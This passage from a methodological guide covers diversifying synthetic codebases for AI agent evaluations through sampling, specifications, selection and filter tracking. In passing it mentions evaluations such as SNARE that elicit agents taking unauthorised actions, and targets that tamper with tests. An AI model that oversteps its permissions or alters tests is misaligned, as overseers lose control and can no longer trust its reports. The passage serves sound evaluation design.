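you were asked for just one.
Leave out any project with a probability of 0.05 or more.
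Return JSON. Do not write any code yet.
```

An invented reply could contain these ideas:

| Purpose | Stack | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Orders spare parts for a lift repair firm | Python, FastAPI | 0.04 |
| Arranges shift swaps for hospital porters | Python, Django | 0.04 |
| Checks meter readings for a water company | Java, Spring Boot | 0.03 |
| Calculates royalties for a music publisher | Python, FastAPI | 0.03 |
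| Validates tickets for a bus operator | Go, Gin | 0.03 |
| Sends recall notices for a food wholesaler | TypeScript, NestJS | 0.02 |
| Parses cargo manifests for a port | Rust, Axum | 0.02 |
| Analyses noise readings near an airport | Python, FastAPI | 0.02 |
| Schedules print runs for a newspaper | C#, ASP.NET Core | 0.01 |
| Compiles lighting cues for a theatre | Rust, Axum | 0.01 |

The probabilities add up to 0.25. If they were accurate, three-quarters of the generator's single proposals would be projects missing from this list, such as the common ones that the limit excludes.

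For variety, the evaluator should build all ten ideas or draw from them evenly. Drawing in proportion to the probabilities would favour the generator's defaults, especially if the prompt set no upper limit on them and one booking system had a probability of 0.4. The evaluator should also check the list, because several of the ideas are still systems for updating business records and three use FastAPI. The request leaves out engineers and folders, so the generator will probably use its defaults for both when it builds the projects.

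#### What the probabilities mean

The stated probabilities may not be calibrated. To check an idea with a stated probability of 0.04, the evaluator could ask for a single project in each of several hundred fresh sessions and count how often the idea comes up. It might never appear.

In the test with US states, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 from the states' frequencies in the RedPajama corpus (zero would be a perfect match). When the model was asked for one state at a time, its answers had a divergence of 16.2 from the same frequencies. Its stated probabilities therefore matched the corpus better than they matched its own answers, but this comparison covered only one simple question. For software projects, the corresponding frequencies are unknown unless the evaluator builds a reference distribution.

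The probabilities can be useful even if they are wrong. In the creative tasks, lowering the limit in the prompt generally made the answers more diverse. On the factual questions, GPT-4.1's coverage was highest with a limit near 0.1 and fell slightly at 0.01, while limits below 0.01 often led to empty replies. Accuracy also declined as the limit fell. A good limit for project ideas could be quite different, because there are far more possible projects than states, so an evaluator should try several limits and read the results.

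### Random strings in the prompt

Models are bad at choosing randomly when simply asked to. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to roll a fair die in separate requests, it nearly always gave the same number. Telling a generator to "pick a random industry" may therefore just produce its default industry.

In String Seed of Thought, a technique by Misaki and Akiba, the model first writes a random-looking string and then works out its choice from that string. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) mentions it among recent prompting techniques for diverse samples.

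Suppose the ten ideas above are numbered from 0 to 9 and the generator writes the string `mx7q`. The ASCII codes of its characters are 109, 120, 55 and 113, which add up to 397. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 7, so the generator builds idea 7, the noise analysis. The generator may tend to write similar strings, but changing one character usually changes the remainder, so the choice of ideas can be more evenly spread than the strings. For an open-ended request, the generator could use one part of the string to choose the industry and another to choose the kind of program.

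The method works only if the model carries out the calculation. If it writes a string and then chooses the booking system anyway, the string has no effect. An evaluator can check the choice by repeating the calculation with a program. The string also can't add ideas to the list, so if all ten ideas are booking systems, the model will still choose a booking system.

A program could supply the string instead, which would at least remove any habits in how the model writes strings. Pasting random characters at the top of a prompt without telling the model how to use them gives it no reason to change the theme. None of the studies discussed here tests random strings on codebases. A program that generates the string can also pick the features itself, as the next section discusses.

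### Base models

Later training concentrates a model's outputs on fewer options, and using a base model avoids this. A base model continues a document and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the evaluator has to write the start of a suitable document. This could be a numbered list of a company's internal software, with a few varied entries followed by the number of the next one. The base model then writes a new entry, and a model that has had the later training builds the project from it.

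The best evidence comes from poems written by Tulu 3 70B. After preference training, the model's diversity score was around 30% with Verbalized Sampling and 10.8% with separate requests. The base model scored 45.4%. So the prompt recovered a large part of the lost diversity, but the base model's poems were still much more diverse.

Some of that lead may be of little use to an evaluator, because incoherent poems also raise the score. The document's opening should look like something a person wrote, since base models repeated themselves heavily after the assistant-style opening that Fortier and colleagues tried. Many of the strongest models are available only in their trained form.

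### Several generators

An evaluator can also divide the projects among several generators. This reduces repetition of a feature only if the generators have different defaults for it. In the library study by Twist and colleagues, three of the models each had a different library that they always used for deep-learning projects, so dividing such projects equally among those three would reduce the most common library's share from 100% to 33%. For database projects, all eight models nearly always used SQLAlchemy, so mixing them would change almost nothing. These models are old, but an evaluator can easily run the same comparison on current ones.

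Combining models had a similarly limited effect on metaphors in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues. Combining all 15 models raised the average dissimilarity, but river metaphors still dominated the answers about time. Effective rank also rose, from 17.4 within a model to 43.7 overall, partly because the combined set had more answers. It had 750 per topic, whereas the 50 answers from one model can vary in at most 49 directions.

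#### Changing the model that writes the scenarios

Gupta and colleagues tested how the choice of model affects the scenarios that Bloom generates. They had Opus 4.1 write 100 short scenarios about political bias, then varied the set-up and classified the results by topic, political slant, realism and diversity. Replacing Opus 4.1 with GPT-5, or giving the model web search, made the scenarios largely neutral. Grok 4 wrote more scenarios with a Democratic slant than any other model. Adding politically charged examples to the prompt produced more scenarios at both ends of the political spectrum.

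More reasoning, by contrast, had no meaningful effect on the mix of scenarios. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the effect varied by task. Telling models to think step by step before each single answer raised the average diversity score from 11 to 12 for poems and from 30 to 40 for jokes, but coverage on factual questions fell from 10% to 8%.

The mix can change without becoming more varied. A set of scenarios that are nearly all neutral varies less in political slant than a mixed set. For codebases, web search might lead a generator to real but less familiar software, or to the same popular tutorials every time. The experiment used political prompts, so it doesn't show which is more likely for codebases.

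The choice of model can also affect the evaluation's result. When Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios the same and changed only the model that played the user and the tools, the measured rates of behaviour shifted substantially. An evaluator who mixes generators should therefore record which one wrote each project and calculate the target's rate of misconduct separately for each generator.

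## Assigning specifications and selecting finished projects

A program can randomly choose a project's theme, stack, layout, age, team size and naming style before the model receives the request. The model then only has to write code that matches this specification, and if it does, its defaults no longer affect those six features.

### Attribute-controlled generation

This method goes back to AttrPrompt, which Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. They used GPT-3.5 to write texts for training topic classifiers. In their plain prompt, they asked for a *New York Times* article on a given topic. In AttrPrompt, they also specified a subtopic, length, writing style and location, which a program picked at random for each request. GPT-3.5 had generated candidate attributes and values, and people had chosen the best ones.

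A classifier labelled 68.01% of the articles generated with the plain prompt as about North America and 0.69% as about Africa. Models trained on AttrPrompt texts were more accurate, and AttrPrompt matched the plain prompt's results with only 5% of its query budget. Prompts that repeated the same attribute values did substantially worse than prompts with random ones, so the improvement didn't come just from giving GPT-3.5 more detail.

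Later methods differ mainly in where the values come from. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) draws them from hand-picked lists, with more than 50 attributes for some hospital discharge letters. *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (2025) uses a model to extract values, such as the genres and lengths of film reviews, from real examples.

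*TreeSynth* (2025) criticises fixed lists of attributes and instead divides the space of possible texts into branches, then divides each branch again. A tree of back-end projects might split by purpose first, then split record-keeping systems by industry. *CircuitSynth* (2026) argues that trees handle overlapping categories badly. For example, a system that parses a port's cargo manifests and shows them on a website would belong on two branches.

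None of these methods was designed for codebases, and evidence suggests that specifying attributes alone isn't enough to match the variety of real data. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that an earlier generator with detailed control over attributes still produced data that was less varied than data from real sources. Yu and colleagues found that AttrPrompt texts had a larger vocabulary than texts from plain prompts, but a much smaller one than real texts.

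### An example with 40 specifications

Suppose an evaluator wants 40 projects and has estimated from real repositories how common each theme and stack is. Six themes and four stacks make 24 pairs. The evaluator rules out four, including a command-line tool built on the web framework Next.js, which leaves 20.

Each specification also has one of three layouts, one of three ages, one of three team sizes and one of two naming styles. The evaluator rules out a team of 30 on a month-old project. That leaves 960 possible specifications, far too many to build.

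*Pairwise coverage* requires only that every compatible pair of values occur in at least one project. There are 174 such pairs, and each specification contains 15 of them. A simple program repeatedly adds the specification with the most uncovered pairs. When every pair is covered, it fills the remaining slots so that the totals come close to the real shares. The table shows one possible result for theme and stack.

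| Theme | Next.js | FastAPI | Spring Boot | Rust, no framework | Total | Total at real shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Reporting dashboard | 4 | 3 | 1 | – | 8 | 8 |
| File importer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Message relay | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Command-line tool | – | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Document parser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 40 | |
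| Total at real shares | 16 | 14 | 8 | 2 | | 40 |

Covering every compatible theme in each language moves the set slightly away from the real shares. Rust would get only two projects at its real share, but it needs at least five because it has five compatible themes.

One of the 40 specifications might be:

```
theme:   file importer
stack:   Java, Spring Boot
layout:  one folder per feature
age:     8 years
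team:    5 people
naming:  abbreviations
```

The program should turn "8 years" into details the generator can use, such as the library versions of that period. Otherwise, the generator may write a project that looks new and only mention the age in the README.

Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that any given combination of three or more values appears in the set. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) measures coverage as the share of possible combinations that a set contains. By that measure, the 40 specifications cover about 4% of the 960 combinations. The set may contain no old Java projects with one developer, so it could miss a target that tampers with tests only in those projects.

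Forty slots aren't always enough to cover even pairs of values. The set needs at least as many projects as there are compatible pairs of values between any two features, so ten themes and eight stacks could require 80 projects. The evaluator would then have to merge some values or cover only the pairs that are common in real repositories.

A large number of combinations can also give a false impression of variety. In SNARE, Qu and colleagues combined lists of unauthorised actions, forms of permission, workflows and starting files, excluding workflows that didn't suit an action. This gave about 21,600 combinations, but 3,914 remained after they merged those that differed only superficially.

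### Open features and even spreads

The generator still chooses everything outside the six assigned features, including the product's name, the lead engineer's name, the database library and how the code handles errors. All 40 projects could therefore have a lead engineer named Maya. The program can assign names from a list too, but no specification can cover every detail of a codebase. The evaluator should therefore inspect a first batch, find the unassigned features that repeat most, and add those to the specification.

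The generator can also ignore an assigned feature and use its default instead. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, a model checks each sample against its requirements and gives a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation. For codebases, a program can do much of this checking by comparing the dependencies and file tree with the specification.

Giving every value the same share overrepresents rare values. If the 40 projects were split evenly among the four stacks, Rust would have ten instead of the two that match its real share. Ten of the 40 projects would need a different stack to match the real mix, compared with three in the table above.

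Weighting the results by each stack's real share would correct the estimated overall rate of misconduct, but unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If results vary equally in every stack, 40 evenly divided projects give about as much information as 31 projects in the real proportions. The set in the table gives about as much as 38. An even spread is still useful for comparing stacks, because ten Rust projects give a more precise estimate for Rust than two do.

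An even spread can also make individual examples less typical, as in the AttrPrompt study. Yu and colleagues gave six parts of the world as possible locations for articles. One generated article on the federal budget was about a German agency for civic education, while the real articles they quote on the same topic were about Detroit's debts and the US Postal Service. The German article adds variety, but it isn't obviously closer to what the newspaper prints.

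### Seeding from real material

A program can draw only the values that someone has listed. Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that handmade lists of personas or scenarios limit variety to what their designers anticipated. Real material can supply ideas the evaluator wouldn't have thought of.

OSS-Instruct, a 2023 method for making training data, prompts a model to write a new programming problem inspired by a short snippet of open-source code. An evaluator could ask for a whole project instead. A function that calculates tides might lead to a harbour scheduling system. An ordinary web handler gives the generator far fewer ideas and could easily lead to another booking system, so the evaluator should choose varied snippets.

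A persona is a short description of a person, such as a beekeeper who sells honey at three markets. Asking what software this person would need should change the project's industry and vocabulary. It may do less to change the kind of software, because a beekeeper, a florist and a baker could all end up with inventory systems. The evaluator can reduce this repetition by assigning the kind of software separately and using the persona only for the setting.

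Requirements taken from real software determine more of what a program does. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 38 GitHub projects for *RAL-Bench*, which tests whether models can build complete applications. They reduced each project's README and source code to a short request, such as to implement a pure Python library for steganography (hiding messages inside other files, such as images). The projects range from a mail client to a tool that blocks suspicious logins.

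Pan and colleagues don't prescribe a layout because they want to see whether models can work one out. An evaluator who copied this method would get projects with varied purposes, but they might all have the generator's default layout. The 38 projects are also all written in Python.

Real material also brings three risks:

- **Licence:** A generated project may reproduce enough of a snippet for the original licence to apply, which matters if the evaluator publishes the set. A short requirement carries less of this risk because it contains no code.
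- **Recognition:** The RAL-Bench projects include Requests and Celery, which many Python programmers know. A target may recognise a close imitation and wonder why its names have changed.
- **Contamination:** The target may have seen the original project, including its bug fixes, during training. Pan and colleagues avoided projects from existing benchmarks, but that doesn't remove famous repositories from a model's training data.

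Less well-known projects reduce the last two risks, and so does combining requirements from several projects.

### Choosing from a larger pool

An evaluator can also generate more projects than needed and keep a varied selection, which may be affordable. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SecProbe* that a small repository with a security task cost about $0.64 to generate. At that price, generating 100 candidates to keep 40 would add about $38. Running all 353 *SecProbe* tasks once on 18 combinations of model and harness would cost about $5,000, or roughly $0.80 per run. At that rate, testing the 40 selected projects on the same combinations would cost over $550. Larger codebases would cost more to generate.

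Selecting among ideas before building anything uses even fewer resources. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes this approach for front-end training tasks. The developers generated a large pool of short ideas, removed duplicates, and grouped the rest with a method that maximises the Vendi score. They then added a stack, layout and list of features to a representative idea from each group. However, selecting among ideas can't remove repetition that the generator introduces when it writes the code.

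#### Farthest-point selection

Farthest-point selection starts with one project, then repeatedly adds the project that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the selection. This table gives invented distances (1 minus cosine similarity) between five finished projects.

| | ParcelHub | ClinicFlow | StockPilot | Parser | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParcelHub | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
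| ClinicFlow | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| StockPilot | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Parser | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Relay | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0 |

If the evaluator starts with ParcelHub, the parser comes second because it is the farthest away, at 0.60. The distance to the nearest selected project is then 0.10 for ClinicFlow, 0.15 for StockPilot, and 0.45 for the relay, so the relay comes third. StockPilot would be fourth, but its distance of 0.15 suggests that the remaining projects would add little variety.

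The method tries to maximise the smallest distance between any two selected projects. It is fast because it compares each candidate only with the projects already selected. Its main weakness is that it favours outliers, including broken or incoherent projects, so the evaluator should run the build check first. It also ignores how common each kind of project is, so record-keeping systems make up three of the five candidates but only one of the first three choices.

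#### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process picks a selection at random but makes varied selections more likely. It gives each possible selection a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two projects with similarity s, the determinant is:

`1 − s²`

ParcelHub and ClinicFlow have a similarity of 0.90, so their determinant is 0.19. ParcelHub and the parser have a similarity of 0.40 and a determinant of 0.84, which makes that pair about 4.4 times as likely. For three projects with pairwise similarities a, b and c, it is:

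`1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²`

This gives 0.53 for ParcelHub, the parser and the relay, and 0.04 for the three record-keeping systems.

The determinant depends on every similarity in the selection, whereas farthest-point selection uses only the nearest neighbour. The evaluator can also scale each project's entries in the matrix by its quality, which makes poor outliers less likely to be selected. Repeated draws also give different varied selections from the same pool. The time needed for exact sampling grows with the cube of the pool's size, which is manageable for a few hundred projects. Finding the single best selection is much harder, so programs usually approximate it by adding one project at a time.

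#### Quality-diversity archives

A quality-diversity archive divides the possible projects into cells, such as one for each compatible pair of theme and stack, and keeps the best project found for each cell. A new FastAPI parser replaces the archived one only if it scores higher, and its score is never compared with a booking system's. The usual version of the method also creates new candidates by altering archived projects.

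This is a good way to get a sound project in every cell, but it needs a reliable quality score and may take many attempts to fill the difficult cells. It doesn't compare projects in different cells, so they could all still have the same engineer and error handling. The quality score can also introduce repetition. If a judge model gives neat, conventional code higher scores, the archive will select for that style in all 20 cells.

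Farthest-point selection and determinantal point processes don't need a list of cells, but they depend on the embedding. If the embedding mostly reflects the README, they may select 40 projects with different READMEs and nearly the same code.

### Training a model to vary the plans

Asthana and colleagues train a separate model to choose varied plans for conversations, and a language model then writes a conversation from each plan. The conversations are between tutors and students, or between people seeking and giving emotional support. Each plan lists the speakers' moves in order, such as asking a question or giving a hint.

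Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to favour the plan with the highest reward. Asthana and colleagues instead train a generative flow network to produce each plan with a probability proportional to its reward. If three plans had rewards of 5, 3 and 2, an ideal network would produce them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The reward measures how closely a plan resembles the plans of real conversations.

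Generated conversations were compared with real ones by how far the order of moves differed, where zero is a perfect match. In tutoring, the difference was 0.145 for the flow network, 0.267 for reinforcement learning with the same reward, and 0.367 for a language model that wrote whole conversations. Two sets of real conversations differed by 0.063. The flow network also did best on emotional support.

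These figures describe the plans, and Asthana and colleagues didn't test whether the finished text follows those plans. They trained a classifier to tell finished conversations from real ones, and it could still do so easily for the flow network's conversations, although the other methods' conversations were usually even easier to distinguish. The exception was emotional support written by GPT-5.6-terra, where reinforcement learning's conversations were harder to distinguish than the flow network's when the classifier could use every feature, including message length.

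An evaluator who has six features and a table of their real frequencies can sample from the table with an ordinary program and doesn't need this method. The method could be worthwhile for longer plans in which each step depends on the ones before, such as a project's commit history. It would also need many real examples. Asthana and colleagues trained on 2,500 tutoring conversations and 1,040 emotional support conversations.

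### How later steps narrow the set

#### Build checks

A varied set of specifications can lose much of its variety when the evaluator discards projects that don't run. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini the same 100 prompts, then tried to run each of the 300 projects in a clean environment with only the dependencies the agent had listed.

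| Language | Projects written | Projects that ran | Share of all projects | Share of working projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 120 | 107 | 40% | 52% |
| JavaScript | 105 | 65 | 35% | 32% |
| Java | 75 | 33 | 25% | 16% |

Discarding the failures would therefore make Python the majority language. The effect depends on the generator. With Gemini alone, Java's share would fall from 25% to 10%, but with Claude Code alone it would rise slightly to 27%, because Claude Code's Java projects ran as often as its Python ones. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may fail less often.

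To keep the planned mix, the evaluator can retry a failed specification until an attempt produces a working project. At Gemini's 28% success rate for Java, this would take three to four attempts on average. Retrying preserves the number of Java projects but may favour simple ones. Having an agent repair the failed project instead reduces this bias, if the evaluator checks that the repair didn't remove the difficult parts.

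#### Adaptive search

Some evaluations run the scenarios that trigger the behaviour more often than the others. Qu and colleagues divide SNARE's scenarios into 120 cells, one for each combination of 24 kinds of unauthorised action and five forms of permission. They choose cells using Thompson sampling, which estimates each cell's trigger rate and the uncertainty in that rate. Before each round, it draws a plausible rate for every cell and favours the cells with the highest draws. A cell with few runs has an uncertain rate, so it still has a chance of being chosen.

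An unrestricted search could concentrate the runs on a few kinds of action, so Qu and colleagues gave each of the 24 kinds at least 15 and at most 30 of the 500 runs per target. The minimums take up 360 runs and leave 140 for the search to allocate. Even if the search concentrated those 140 as much as the limits allow, the effective number of kinds would be about 21.5.

The limits preserve variety in the kinds of action but don't apply to the five forms of permission within each kind. Two targets can also end up with different mixes of scenarios, which makes their overall rates harder to compare. The share of failures found by the search didn't rise over time, and the trigger rate stayed roughly flat from round to round.

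Qu and colleagues describe their results as elicitation rates, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. The search favours productive cells, and every run includes one or two small changes that add pressure to overstep. An evaluator who wants the rate in ordinary use should keep a separate set of scenarios that the search can't influence.

### SecProbe and stated coverage

SecProbe, which tests whether coding agents can find and repair security weaknesses, is an example of what an evaluator can report about a generated set. Luo and colleagues specify a weakness, a language, a kind of software and several measures of difficulty for every task. The finished set has 353 tasks in six languages and covers 151 types from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

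The 353 tasks cover 151 types of weakness. The most common type, XML injection, accounts for only eight tasks, and the 20 most common types together account for 30% of the set. The average is 2.3 tasks per type, which is too few to measure how well an agent handles any one of them. Covering every type in every language would take 906 tasks if every type were compatible with every language.

Some features also tend to occur together in the set, partly for good reasons. Luo and colleagues clustered the task descriptions and found eight application themes. In the theme of native C++ libraries, 83% of tasks concern memory safety, a problem that most Python code doesn't have.

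No two task descriptions have a cosine similarity above 0.90, and the median similarity between a task and its nearest neighbour is 0.74. Luo and colleagues conclude that the set has no near-duplicate descriptions, but without a baseline, 0.90 is an arbitrary limit. The embeddings cover only titles and descriptions, so two tasks with different descriptions could still have very similar code.

The repositories' sizes suggest that a minimum in a specification can become the typical value. Luo and colleagues required at least 1,000 lines of code in each task's secure reference version, and the vulnerable versions that agents receive have a median of 1,009 lines. The specification also requires at least three vulnerabilities, and the most common combination is three vulnerabilities affecting three files. An evaluator who wants varied sizes should draw a target size for each project instead of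 setting one minimum for all.

These statistics describe only accepted tasks. SecProbe allows up to ten rounds of repair and then discards any task that still fails its checks. Luo and colleagues don't report the languages or weaknesses of the discarded tasks, so readers can't tell how much discarding them changed the mix.

### Measuring after every filter

The evaluator can detect narrowing by recording the same features before and after each filter. This invented log follows the 40 specifications from the earlier example.

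| Stage | Projects | Next.js | FastAPI | Spring Boot | Rust | Theme and stack pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 40 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 20 of 20 |
| After the build check | 28 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 14 of 20 |
| After a realism review | 24 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 12 of 20 |

The two filters have raised FastAPI's share from 33% to 46% and removed eight of the 20 pairs. The final set alone wouldn't show whether the generator, the build check or the review was responsible. A workable procedure is:

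1. Write the specifications and record their features, including theme, stack and layout.
2. Generate a small batch, look for repetition in the features left open, and add the worst cases to the specification.
3. Generate the full set and record the features again from the finished code, since the generator may not have followed every instruction.
4. After each filter, compare the shares, pairs and similarity scores with those from the previous stage.
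5. Refill each lost slot from its original specification, then run every filter on the replacement.
6. After the evaluation, record how many runs each project received, because an adaptive search can narrow a set that was varied when the runs began.

Discarded projects should stay on file with the reason for their removal. If most of the rejected projects are Java services missing the same dependency, repairing the build instructions will restore more variety than generating new projects.

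Renaming is useful when repeated names are the only remaining problem. A script could turn ParcelHub into Tidewarden, Maya into Ingrid and `Shipment` into `Consignment` in a few seconds. The top share of each name would fall, and a search for matching text would find fewer duplicates. But the folders, dependencies, database tables, order of operations and planted bug would all stay the same, so the renamed project would still belong to the same family in the statistics. If the structure repeats too, the evaluator has to change the specification and have the generator write the project again.
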